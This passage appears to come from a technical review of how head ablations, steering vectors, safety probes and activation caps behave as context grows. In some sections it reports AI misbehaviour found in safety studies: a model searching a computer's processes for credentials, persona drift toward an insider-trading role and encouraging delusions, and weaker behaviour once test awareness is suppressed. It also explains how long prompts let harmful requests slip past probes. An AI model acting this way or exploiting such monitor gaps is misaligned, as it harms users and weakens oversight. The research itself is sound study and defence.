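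*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that counting copied tokens misses heads that find a passage the model then paraphrases or reasons about. Newer methods measure attention from the question to the relevant passage. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such a measure on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens that mix text and images, and took the top 5% of heads at each length. A fixed attention threshold would probably have selected fewer heads in longer inputs, simply because attention is spread over more tokens.

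The table compares removing retrieval heads with removing random heads. The OLMo-2 result comes from *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) and covers contexts of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. The two document tests used contexts of 128,000 tokens.

| Model and test | All heads intact | Without retrieval heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, hidden fact | 100% | 0% | 100% |
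| Qwen2.5, hidden fact | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, long documents | 48.2% | 5.7% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, slides | 71.2% | 8.9% | 52.6% |

Ablating random heads did no harm in the hidden-fact tests but lowered scores by 16 to 19 points on the documents. The tests differ in model and difficulty as well as length, so length may not explain the difference. Still, a long-context ablation needs its own random control, like the one McKenzie and colleagues used when they ablated features behind resistance to steering.

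In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing retrieval heads caused severe failures at every length and depth tested. The scores were so close to zero that we can't tell from them whether the model depends on these heads more at 128,000 tokens than at 8,000. Masking 10% of heads often made the model repeat itself until it reached the token limit, but masking only the top 1% left considerable ability. Repeating the 1% ablation at each length could test whether the dependence grows with context length.

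The most important heads also change with length. Across six models, 71% of the top heads for finding text at 8,000 tokens, and 60% of those for images, were still among the top heads at 128,000. Yet masking the heads chosen at one length also disrupted retrieval at the other. Masking the 8,000-token set in inputs of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens reduced accuracy to 9.1% for text and 0% for images. Masking the 128,000-token set in inputs of 8,000 to 35,000 tokens reduced both to 0%.

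This is good evidence that masking a set of heads found on moderately long inputs can disable retrieval in much longer ones. It doesn't show that every head in the set matters at both lengths, because the heads found at both lengths could cause the whole effect. Masking only the heads unique to one length would test that.

The effect of ablation also depends on which tokens it covers. Li and colleagues masked heads both while the model read the input (prefill) and while it answered, because masking them only during the answer did much less harm. Some retrieval therefore happens during prefill. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) shows that a later ablation can still work when its target is specific. In tasks on long lists, the team zeroed selected heads only from the point where the model's reasoning moved on to the next item. This impaired the model's ability to name that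 item more than zeroing the same number of heads from the same layers without that selection.

When some heads are masked, others may take over during a long answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) tested this in texts of 5,000 tokens by masking the heads that were retrieving at a given step and checking whether new ones started retrieving. Under heavy masking, retrieval often collapsed later in the answer, leaving no active retrieval heads. Scoring an ablation only on the first few generated tokens could therefore underestimate its effect.

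### Reference activations from shorter prompts

Most of these experiments set a head's output to zero, which can disrupt later layers even if the head is irrelevant to the task, as *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains. The alternatives are mean ablation and resampling, which uses the head's output from another, randomly chosen prompt.

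On short prompts, the choice between zero and mean ablation often makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score on maths word problems by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on individual units in seven models. In five of them, the average activation was close to zero and the two methods' results correlated at 0.99 or more. In GPT-2, where averages were often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.54.

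That agreement may not last as the context grows, because a head's typical output can change with length. For example, suppose two heads each give the same output on every prompt of a given length. The first head has an attention sink with a score 10 above the other tokens. The sink's value is 0, and the other tokens' values average 5. The head's output rises from 0.02 at 100 tokens to 2.1 at 16,000, because the sink loses attention to the growing number of other tokens. The second head attends to a key token with a value of 10 and a score 6 above the rest, whose values are 0. Its output falls from 8.0 to 0.25 over the same increase in length.

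Neither head distinguishes one 16,000-token prompt from another, so an ablation meant to remove prompt-specific information should have no effect, but the table shows that it does.

| Replacement in a 16,000-token prompt | Change in the first head's output | Change in the second head's output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2.1 | −0.25 |
| Mean from 100-token prompts | −2.1 | +7.8 |
| Mean from 16,000-token prompts | 0 | 0 |

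For the first head, zero is a normal output in short prompts but an unusual one in long prompts. A researcher who compared zero and mean ablation only on short prompts would find that they agree and miss the problem. For the second head, substituting the short-prompt mean in a long prompt makes the output more than 30 times as large. This is closer to steering than to ablation, and could make an almost inactive head look essential. Resampling from a 100-token prompt would have the same effect. With real text, it would also insert information from the other prompt, more strongly than the head would normally write it in a long context.

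Common ways of handling unequal lengths can introduce this bias unintentionally. For some methods, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses a separate replacement value for each position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and one shared value for all later positions. For resampling, it pads a shorter prompt on the left until the lengths match. These choices are reasonable when prompts differ by a few tokens. But with a 20-token reference and a 60,000-token transcript, the shared value would cover more than 99.9% of the positions, and almost all the resampled activations would come from padding.

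## From short chats to agents and production traffic

A developer who tunes a steering vector in short chats and then uses it in a coding agent changes several things at once, including the output format, tools, context length and task. *Present but Rescaled* (Pinto, 2026) isolated the format as far as possible by giving models the same requests in a chat and in an agent loop. The vector stayed about as strong inside the models, but the dose needed for half its effect changed, in some models by more than a third.

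### The same request in two formats

Pinto added standard difference-of-means refusal vectors at every token. Some vectors increased refusals and others reduced them, depending on which direction left room for change in both the chat and agent settings. Each test used 200 requests. In the chat setting, the model received the request directly. In the agent setting, the same text was placed inside a ReAct prompt, a format in which the model writes a thought, calls a tool and reads the result before continuing. The dummy tools always returned the same values, so differences in tool results couldn't affect the comparison.

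At every dose, Pinto also tested at least five random vectors of the same norm. The code recomputed the whole transcript at each turn instead of reusing the KV cache, so that steered entries from earlier turns could not affect the results. Pinto notes that a working cache would have given the same numbers, because the vector was on in every turn. Recomputing would matter more in a session where someone switches the vector on halfway.

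The first version of the paper compared the two settings by dividing the change in refusals in the agent by the change in chat, at one dose or a few neighbouring ones. For vectors that lower refusal, this ratio ranged from 0.43 to 2.00 across six models. A later version rejects this use of the ratio because a single ratio can't show whether the agent format changed the dose a model needs or the largest effect the vector can have.

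The ratio also depends heavily on the dose. The table shows this for two made-up S-shaped curves of equal steepness, both rising from 0% to 100%. The chat curve passes 50% at a dose of 33.0, and the agent curve passes it at 20.6.

| Dose | Effect in chat | Effect in the agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4% | 22% | 5.4 |
| 25 | 25% | 68% | 2.8 |
| 40 | 68% | 93% | 1.4 |
| 60 | 92% | 99% | 1.1 |

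The curves are the same in every row, yet the ratio falls from 5.4 to 1.1. Near the top of both curves, the ratio approaches 1 whichever way the agent curve has moved. Pinto also found this kind of ambiguity in real data, where 9 of 80 pairs of measurements from curves that had moved in opposite directions had ratios too close to tell apart.

### How far the dose moves

The later version fits an S-shaped curve to the refusal rates in each setting and compares the half-effect doses, which are the doses at the curves' midpoints. This method requires at least five doses that span a factor of four and lie on both sides of the midpoint. Only one of the 25 sets of doses that the first version had tested in both settings met these requirements, so Pinto ran new sweeps on six models.

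Making Llama-3.1-8B refuse more often took a higher dose in the agent than in chat, 5.85 instead of 4.84. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B each took 62% of their chat dose, which for Qwen2.5-7B meant 20.6 instead of 33.0. Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear shift. For vectors that make refusals rarer, the half-effect dose was lower in the agent than in chat for both Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B.

These changes are large enough to matter in practice. A developer who reused Qwen2.5-7B's half-effect dose from chat in the agent would be applying 1.6 times the agent's half-effect dose. With the made-up curves above, the behaviour would appear in 87% of cases instead of 50%. The fitted curves also changed shape between the two settings, so a correction that works at the midpoint may be wrong for weaker or stronger effects.

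The evidence that the dose can move in either direction is much weaker, because it comes from Llama alone. Llama's shift keeps its sign but is no longer clearly different from zero if the fit leaves out doses above the point where the vector stops separating the two settings better than random vectors do. OLMo-2-7B also shifted upward when Pinto steered it towards more refusals, but Pinto excluded this result as an artefact. At the highest dose, none of the model's 200 chat responses and only two of its agent responses were coherent. The fitting code dropped this dose from the chat curve but kept it in the agent curve, where it gave those two responses far too much weight.

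The study's quality control also calls for some caution. An autonomous research loop designed and ran most of the experiments under Pinto's direction, and a later audit found that some controls were weaker than their names suggested. For instance, the random vectors served as a check at each dose, but Pinto never subtracted their effect before fitting the curves. Subtracting it would leave the conclusion unchanged for five of the eight combinations of model and steering direction.

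### Explanations that failed

Pinto tested three simple explanations for the shift and rejected all of them.

The agent prompt might make the residual stream larger, so that the same dose is a smaller relative push. Pinto argues that this would shift the required dose in the same direction in every model. That argument depends on Llama, the one model whose required dose shifted in the opposite direction. But a larger stream should also raise the required dose, and most models needed a lower dose in agent prompts.

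The unsteered activations might also already point partly along the steering vector, and do so more in one setting than in the other. If c is the cosine between the activation and the vector, and g is the dose divided by the activation's length, then the cosine after steering is

(c + g) / √(1 + 2cg + g²)

Reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes g = 0.58 when c = 0, but only g = 0.37 when c = 0.2. A modest difference in alignment could therefore produce a shift as large as Qwen's. The alignments Pinto measured did not reproduce the observed shifts, but the main check looked only at the last prompt token, while the vector acts on every token.

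Finally, a unit of dose might move the activations further in one setting than in the other. The first version measured how much of the vector remained at a late layer. The amount in the agent was 0.83 to 1.16 times that in chat, with Qwen2.5-7B at 0.975 and Llama at 1.16. Correcting the half-effect doses with these ratios hardly changes Qwen's shift (from 33.0 to 20.1 instead of 20.6) and makes Llama's bigger (from 4.84 to 6.8 instead of 5.85). Pinto's own version of this correction covered three combinations in two models and also did not explain the shift.

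A fourth possibility, based on the Bayesian formula of Bigelow and colleagues, is that the agent format changes the log odds of refusing before any steering. The half-effect dose should then move even though each unit of dose still adds the same amount to the log odds. In the first version, this account was fitted to Qwen2.5-7B, and its prediction for induced refusals was off by 67 percentage points.

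Pinto also could not predict the shift. A forecast based on how the vector changes a model's next-token probabilities before the model writes anything had looked promising on the first models. But Pinto published a prediction for Gemma-3-12B before running the sweep, and it failed both tests set in advance. For now, the only way to learn a model's half-effect dose in an agent is to measure it in that setting.

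### A test of format more than length

The measured agent prompt had 188 tokens, compared with 44 in chat. The average Claude Code session in *TraceDance* ended with a context about 330 times as long as that agent prompt. Pinto's episodes were also short. At the half-effect dose, Pinto could confirm that at least 73% of Llama's episodes ran to five turns, but could confirm this for only 4% of another model's. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about the agent format but almost none about attention dilution over tens of thousands of tokens.

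The first version contains direct evidence that the format was responsible. Pinto built up the agent prompt for Qwen2.5-7B one part at a time, and nearly all of the change in the steering effect came with the instructions to write in the ReAct format. Adding tool descriptions and real tool results had no measurable further effect. Steering only until the first tool result reproduced 88% of the effect, and steering only after it reproduced none. However, the comparison does not perfectly isolate the format, because the chat prompt contained an instruction to comply that the agent prompt lacked.

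Pinto copied the steered activations of the whole first prompt into an unsteered run of Qwen2.5-7B and let the model continue without the steering vector, which recovered 2.5 points of a 50-point effect. In Yap's agent tests on the hybrid model Qwen 3.5, by contrast, steering the prompt alone had a clear effect. Qwen2.5-7B uses only ordinary attention, so the difference fits the suggestion that recurrent layers make prompt edits unusually strong. But Pinto's test used only 40 requests and a different behaviour.

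### Vectors moved to other writing tasks

A steering vector can weaken when the task changes, even without an agent. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing styles in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tuned each vector on short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. They tried two layers and a range of doses, and kept the setting that expressed the style most strongly while the text scored at least 75 out of 100 for coherence. They then used these settings to write summaries and emails based on a source document.

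Many styles were much weaker than on the short questions, especially in summaries. Addressing the reader as "you" and organising text under headers transferred poorly in both models. But the tweet style, which was among the ten weakest on the short questions in both models, became much stronger. A short test can therefore lead a developer to discard a vector that would have worked or keep one that won't.

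We can't tell from this comparison why the styles weakened. The new prompts were longer because each contained a whole document, but summaries also call for less personal style than answers to open questions. Subbiah and colleagues also used a different judge model and scale for the new tasks, so part of the gap could come from the scoring. They did not retune the doses either. A new sweep would restore the style if summaries only need a higher dose, as Llama did in Pinto's agent, but not if the vector captured something specific to short answers.

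### Drift in long conversations

Even without steering, a model's behaviour can change over a conversation, so a fixed steering dose is then applied to a different starting state at each turn. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured this drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered questions in its normal role and while playing 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of the characters' activations to the normal activations. A lower projection on it means that the model is further from its usual persona.

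Other language models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models drifted only slightly from their usual persona when discussing coding and writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. In some of these, they eventually encouraged delusions or social isolation.

The text of the latest user message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, so conversation length was not the main cause of movement along it. A 15-turn conversation about emotions tested the persona more severely than one of the same length about code. In one conversation, Qwen accepted the role of an information broker for insider trading, then moved back towards its normal persona after a few ordinary requests for explanations. The turns still interact,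 because each user message responds to what the model wrote before.

To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping. With v as the axis scaled to length 1 and τ as a threshold, the edit is

h′ = h − min(h · v − τ, 0) · v

This is the target method of Herbster and colleagues with the target set at the boundary τ, so tokens below τ move up to τ and other tokens stay where they are.

The team applied the cap at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of projections from the collected normal and role-played answers. On 1,100 prompts that used a persona to obtain harmful answers, capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%. Scores on four benchmarks, covering instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, did not fall overall.

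Those benchmarks consist mostly of short tasks. The evidence from long conversations is a handful of case studies, in which the team replayed the same user messages with the cap on and got more cautious replies. None of these case studies tested whether the model could still write working code under the cap. The threshold lies near the average projection of the model's normal answers, so the cap probably makes slight edits to a large share of ordinary text rather than correcting only rare lapses. An agent's context consists mostly of files and tool output, and the team did not report how often the projections of such tokens fall below a threshold derived from the model's own answers.

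### Probes that miss a request in a long prompt

Google DeepMind ran into the length problem while building production probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then tested the probes on long prompts, made by adding whole code repositories before or after a request. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

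A probe scores each token, then combines the scores into one for the whole prompt, a step called pooling. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with a pooled score above 0. The usual method takes the mean of all the token scores. An attention probe takes a weighted mean with softmax weights, and in this example the harmful tokens' logits are 6 higher than the others'. A third design calculates the mean score of every run of ten tokens and uses the highest mean.

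| Pooling method | Score at 300 tokens | Score at 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.7 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 9.9 | −0.5 |
| Highest ten-token mean | 10 | 10 |

The first two methods miss the request in the long prompt, even though the request's tokens get the same scores as before. The safety classifiers in *LongGuard* had a similar problem with padded passages.

Taking a maximum has the opposite weakness, since a longer prompt has more chances to contain a high score by accident. If each run of tokens independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a falsely high score, the probe would wrongly flag 0.05% of harmless 500-token prompts but 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts.

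Kramár and colleagues tried several probe designs. Their MultiMax probe has multiple heads and adds up each head's highest token score. The design they selected computes an attention-weighted mean within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. They also searched for new designs with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
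|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Selected window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

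The attention probe missed only 10% of short attacks but 88% of long ones, so a test on short prompts would not have revealed the problem. Training on long prompts fixed the probe but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory. The selected probe did almost as well without training on long prompts.

Even with better pooling, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns. The harmful intent in these attacks becomes clear only from the whole conversation, so a ten-token window is poorly suited to detecting them. Passing the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a full language model gave fewer errors than using the probe or the language model alone. The team's results informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs in its public Gemini products.

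### When steering depends on a reading

A probe's failure on long prompts doesn't mean that a steering vector would fail there. The probe only reads activations, and its designers can choose how to pool them. A steering vector changes activations, and the model's attention heads determine how much of that change reaches later tokens. The linear probe missed 99% of the long attacks, although other probes found the relevant information in the same model's activations.

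Conditional steering can have both problems, because a probe's reading decides whether to apply the vector. If the probe uses mean pooling, it may never turn the vector on in a long session, even if the vector itself works perfectly. A developer who measured only the final behaviour would see steering seem to weaken with length, and might increase the steering strength when the fault was in the probe. A probe that uses maximum pooling may instead turn the vector on in many harmless long sessions.

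Capping and the methods of Herbster and colleagues avoid the pooling problem because they test each token separately. They may still make unnecessary edits on long files of code or logs.

### Steering in system cards

Some system cards, the reports companies publish on the abilities and safety of their new models, now include steering experiments on agent transcripts. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a transcript in which the model searched a computer's running processes for login credentials. The researchers steered the model with a sparse-autoencoder feature for unsafe and risky code and generated new continuations of the transcript.

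Steering against the feature made the model search less for credentials and pursue its task by ordinary means. Steering towards it also reduced the search, because the model began to refuse the task as unsafe. In some other settings, moderate steering towards the feature made the harmful action more common, and only stronger steering led to refusal. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the action and disapproval of it.

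A dose-response curve that rises and then falls has no single half-effect dose, and it makes changes in context riskier. Suppose a developer picks a dose just high enough to produce refusals in a short test. If a longer transcript weakens the vector, the same dose could act like a lower one and encourage the action it was supposed to prevent. Tests at zero and at the chosen dose would miss this, so the sweep has to include the doses in between.

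*Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the card, reports smaller effects for emotions and personality. By its account, vectors for positive emotions such as calm raised the rate of destructive tool calls by about 4%, while vectors for negative emotions or for a careful, perfectionist character lowered it by 5% to 6%. The card attributes the decrease to the model deliberating more before acting.

Anthropic also used steering to test whether models behave well only because they recognise a test. It suppressed vectors for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed in an earlier version of Mythos Preview. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but its rates of deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. These results come from automated audits, and real sessions may differ. A tool that describes activations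 in words detected signs of awareness of being tested in 7.6% of audit turns, counting both stated and unstated awareness, but in about 0.3% of roughly 2,700 turns from internal Claude Code sessions.

For the credential experiment, the chart gives the dose as a fraction of the residual stream's average norm at one intermediate layer. This unit is sensible because it allows comparisons between layers and models. But neither the chart nor its caption specifies which tokens were edited or how long the transcript was. Using an average also hides any change in the norm along the transcript.

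The clearest sign of steering in production came with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated June 9, originally described safeguards against helping with frontier AI development. According to the text thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, these safeguards would be invisible to the user and would limit the model's effectiveness through methods such as prompt changes and steering vectors. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers objected strongly, Anthropic withdrew the policy within 48 hours, and it now visibly routes flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

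Safeguards like these depend on a classifier as well as a vector. Google DeepMind's selected probe wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts, about 40 times the share of traffic that Anthropic expected to affect. That probe detects a different kind of request, but a similar error rate in a coding product would silently steer far more ordinary sessions than targeted ones. The quoted passage lists steering vectors as a method but doesn't give a dose, a layer or the tokens to edit, so readers can't tell whether the effect would have been the same at the start of a coding session and 100,000 tokens into it.

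## How evaluations should sample lengths and positions

A single score for a steering vector is an average over the lengths the evaluator tested. In Luo and colleagues' quotation-mark experiment, query steering worked in 88.5% of cases at 1,000 tokens, 82.3% at 2,000, 65.5% at 4,000, 53.8% at 8,000 and 36.4% at 16,000. The table shows how the average for each of the experiment's three methods changes with the mix of lengths.

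| Share of cases at 1K, 2K, 4K, 8K, 16K | Query steering | Attention-input steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20%, 0, 0, 0 | 87.3 | 88.3 | 84.1 |
| 20% each | 65.3 | 77.3 | 78.9 |
| 10%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 30% | 57.2 | 73.9 | 77.1 |

The mix of prompt lengths also changes which method ranks best. SKOP ranks last when most prompts are short and first with the other two mixes. If every prompt had either 1,000 or 16,000 tokens, SKOP would rank above query steering once more than 10% of the prompts were long.

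Even with random sampling, the average score depends on the distribution of lengths. Drawing lengths evenly by token count between 1,000 and 16,000 puts only about 7% of cases below 2,000 tokens and more than half above 8,000. Interpolating between the measured scores then gives query steering an average of about 55%. Drawing evenly on a logarithmic scale puts a quarter of the cases in each doubling and raises the average to about 66%. Either average describes a real product only if its traffic has the corresponding length distribution.

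### A procedure

An evaluation can keep the choice of lengths separate from the choice of weights:

1. Name the deployment population and record its lengths.
2. Choose test lengths on a logarithmic grid, from the length used for tuning to the longest in deployment.
3. Place the relevant text at several depths.
4. Sweep the dose at each length.
5. Report effect, utility and coherence for every cell, meaning every combination of length, depth and dose.
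6. Average last, with weights from the deployment population, and publish the weights.

Defining the target population as "coding agents" is too vague, because the weights depend on whether each case is a session or a model call. Suppose half of all sessions end after 5 calls and half after 95. Sampling sessions gives both kinds equal weight, while sampling calls gives the long sessions 95% of the weight. A developer should sample sessions to estimate how many users will run into a failure, and calls to estimate how many outputs will go wrong.

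A logarithmic grid of context lengths is suitable because dilution depends on the ratio between lengths. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens doubles the number of tokens competing for attention, while going from 15,000 to 16,000 increases it by only about 7%. The grid should include the length at which the intervention was tuned, as a reference point, and the longest contexts in use, because extrapolating from shorter ones is unreliable.

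Evaluators usually state a passage's depth as a percentage of the context, so its distance from the question changes with context length. A passage at 50% depth is 500 tokens from the question in a 1,000-token context and 8,000 tokens from it in a 16,000-token context. Adding a condition in which the passage always ends 200 tokens before the question keeps the distance fixed as the context grows. Evaluators should also report which tokens receive the edit and choose them by the same rule at every length.

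Testing at one fixed dose is the right way to find out whether a setting tuned on short chats still works on longer ones. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) picks a single dose on held-out calibration examples and keeps it for all later tests, so nobody can retune a method for a difficult condition. If the setting fails, only a dose sweep can show whether another dose would have succeeded.

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, shows why testing many doses is not enough. In an older set of runs meant to reduce refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, the response rate was 72% at a dose of 4 and zero at 8, 12, 16 and 32. The whole transition occurred between 4 and 8, so the three higher doses did not help locate it. A small pilot at each context length can locate the transition. A reasonable starting grid is a quarter, half, one, two and four times the short-chat dose.

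Picking the best dose and scoring it on the same items makes a method look better than it is. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a steering benchmark with 500 concepts, avoids this by choosing the dose on half of the instructions and scoring it on the other half. An evaluation that retunes the dose at each context length needs such a split at each length.

### Why averages should come last

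Averages can hide failures within a cell too. *AxBench* scores each response from 0 to 2 for the target concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, then takes the harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero. Suppose half of the responses express the concept but ignore the instruction, scoring 2, 0 and 2, and the other half follow the instruction but lack the concept, scoring 0, 2 and 2. No response is usable, and each scores 0 overall. But averaging each of the three scores across responses first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2 out of 2.

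Summaries of side effects have the same weakness. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, combine eleven measures of side effects into one number. A combined loss of 10 points could mean that all eleven fell by 10, or that two fell by 55 and nine didn't change. The team also publishes the separate results, and it checked whether its main comparison depended on the weights by drawing a million random sets of them. In more than 99.8% of draws from all possible weightings, no other method had both a stronger effect and fewer side effects than a written prompt. When the draws put most of the weight on a few measures, that share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. A developer who doesn't know the future mix of context lengths could run the same check on the weights given to each length.

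Evaluations of conversations should score each turn separately. Herbster and colleagues steered a model with a fixed dose while prompting it to be dismissive, and found that the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by turn 9. The average activation stayed about equally far along the steering direction, so monitoring activations alone would have missed the decline in the text.

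### Designs that separate causes

An intervention's effect can drop between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens for several reasons, and no single kind of long prompt can distinguish them. As far as possible, each design in the table changes only one factor.

| Design | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral padding | Amount of unrelated text | Key passage and question |
| Repeated key passage | Length, filled with copies of the passage | Roughly, the share of relevant text |
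| Relevant evidence | Examples for or against the behaviour | Total length |
| More turns | Number of turns | Total length and most of the text |
| Agent format | Instructions, tools and output format | Total length and task |

*LongGuard* used the first two designs to separate dilution from length. Both designs mainly test utility. To test the steering effect in the same way, the evaluator also has to keep the edited share of the context constant.

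The evidence design needs three versions of the same length, filled with examples that match the behaviour, examples that contradict it, and neutral text.

To test the effect of the number of turns, an evaluator could split the same 16,000 tokens into 4 turns or 40, trimming the filler slightly to offset the formatting tokens that each turn adds. The model's earlier replies should be written in advance and be identical with and without steering. Otherwise, differences in what those replies say would also affect the result. A second run, in which the model writes its own replies, would measure how those replies affect later ones.

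Matching the length of chat and agent prompts is hard when both are short. Pinto considered it impossible because the agent prompt was the chat prompt plus a wrapper, which was 144 tokens long in six of seven set-ups and made the prompt 3.3 to 5.1 times as long. In a 16,000-token context, the same wrapper takes up less than 1%, and cutting 144 tokens of filler makes the lengths equal. Since the half-effect dose can differ between chat and agent prompts, the format needs its own test, even if the evaluator can run it at only one length.

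### Controls at every length

Evaluations have to run the unsteered model at every length, because its behaviour can change with the context too. Luo and colleagues did this for retrieval but not for the quotation marks.

Random vectors show how much of an effect comes from the size of the edit rather than its direction. If random vectors of the same norm damage retrieval as much as the steering vector does, a better direction probably won't help much, but a smaller edit might. When there are several random vectors, as in Pinto's tests, their average effect is the right comparison, since the largest tends to overstate what a random vector does. Yang and colleagues instead made their control by shuffling the labels of the training examples before taking the difference of means. This removes only the concept from the vector and keeps the style of the training text. Shuffling also tends to shorten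 the vector, so it needs rescaling to the original norm.

A written instruction is a useful third control. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, and no steering method produced stronger expression of the target concept than a written prompt without worse side effects overall. Their comparison used short prompts. Models can follow instructions less closely in long conversations, so a steering vector that works less well than a prompt at 1,000 tokens might work better at 64,000.

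The report should also state whether the model reused its KV cache between turns or recomputed it, because the two can be different interventions. The test should handle the cache as the production server does, including after it expires. Evaluators should log how many turns each run reached, since a five-turn test provides little evidence about turn five if most runs end after two.

### Scores that mislead

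Steering often makes answers longer or shorter, and many scores change with length regardless of content. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), stronger steering mostly shortened OLMo-7B's responses but consistently lengthened OLMo-32B's. Pinto found that a refusal score labelled "length-controlled" still correlated with answer length, and that the judge's correction made the correlation stronger.

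Scores summed over tokens are especially vulnerable to differences in answer length. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) re-examined DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of late and early layers to make answers more factual. DoLa's original evaluation summed values that were not true log probabilities, so an answer could gain or lose points just for being longer. Under that scoring, Llama 7B scored 0.64 on one measure of truthfulness with DoLa and 0.41 without it. With true log probabilities, the DoLa score was 0.52, so about half of the gain disappeared. A long-context evaluation should report answer length as an outcome and compare scores among answers of similar length.

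*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes a case where the first output token can't show whether steering worked. The edit, made in the last layer at the last prompt token, changes only the scores for that first token. Steering a weather request towards a tool called "get_news" favours the token "get", which the model was going to write anyway. The model then calls the weather tool as before, so a test that compared only first tokens would wrongly count the steering as a success.

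Skipping or shortening generation saves little when the prompt is long. Generating 500 tokens after a 64,000-token prompt adds less than 1% to the number of tokens processed, although each generated token takes longer than a prompt token.

**Ceilings and floors.** An intervention can barely raise a behaviour that is already at 98%, or lower one that is at 2%. Siu and colleagues divide each gain in the target behaviour by the largest gain possible, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts as 50%, and a rise from 20% to 25% as about 6%. They did not test steering towards refusal, because fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded without steering.

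Dividing an effect by how far the score could still move doesn't help when a model is already guessing, as most of the models in their long-document test were. A model's score can also fall to chance gradually as the context grows, so that a vector appears to do less damage at longer lengths. Running the unsteered model first at every length shows which tasks still allow the score to move in the direction being tested. Reporting log odds alongside percentages makes it easier to compare effects from different starting scores.

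Evaluations should count incoherent runs as failures and report the share of coherent runs in a separate column. Suppose 95% of runs are coherent at 1,000 tokens and 50% at 64,000, and that at each length 80% of the coherent runs show the target behaviour. Counting only coherent runs gives 80% at both lengths, while counting all runs gives 76% and 40%, which is what users would experience. Dropping incoherent runs also leaves different items at each length, probably the easier ones at the long end. In one set-up that Pinto kept in the main results, only 8 of 200 items remained usable in both chat and agent settings at one dose.

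### How many items

The number of items follows from the smallest difference worth detecting. To compare two lengths with different items at each, the usual approximation is

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · p(1 − p) / δ²

where n is the number of items per length, p is the typical success rate and δ is the difference. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. With p = 0.8, a 5-point difference takes about 1,000 items per length and a 10-point difference about 250. Near 50%, where results vary most, the numbers are about 1,570 and 390.

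Testing the same items at every length reduces the number needed to detect a difference. If 10% of items succeed only in the short context and 5% only in the long one, about 470 items are enough to detect the 5-point difference. This pairing also shows how many items changed in each direction. Braun notes that a vector with a positive average effect can have no effect on individual samples, or the opposite of the intended effect, and a small average change can hide many such cases.

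Other features of a design increase the number:

- Testing whether the steering effect itself changes with length means comparing two differences, each between a steered and an unsteered rate. If all four rates are near 80%, a 5-point change takes about 2,000 items per cell.
- Comparing four longer contexts with the shortest one gives chance four opportunities to produce a false alarm. A standard correction raises 1,000 items to about 1,400.
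- Items from the same document are not independent. If 1,000 questions come from 50 documents and results within a document correlate at 0.1, they carry about as much information as 345 independent questions.

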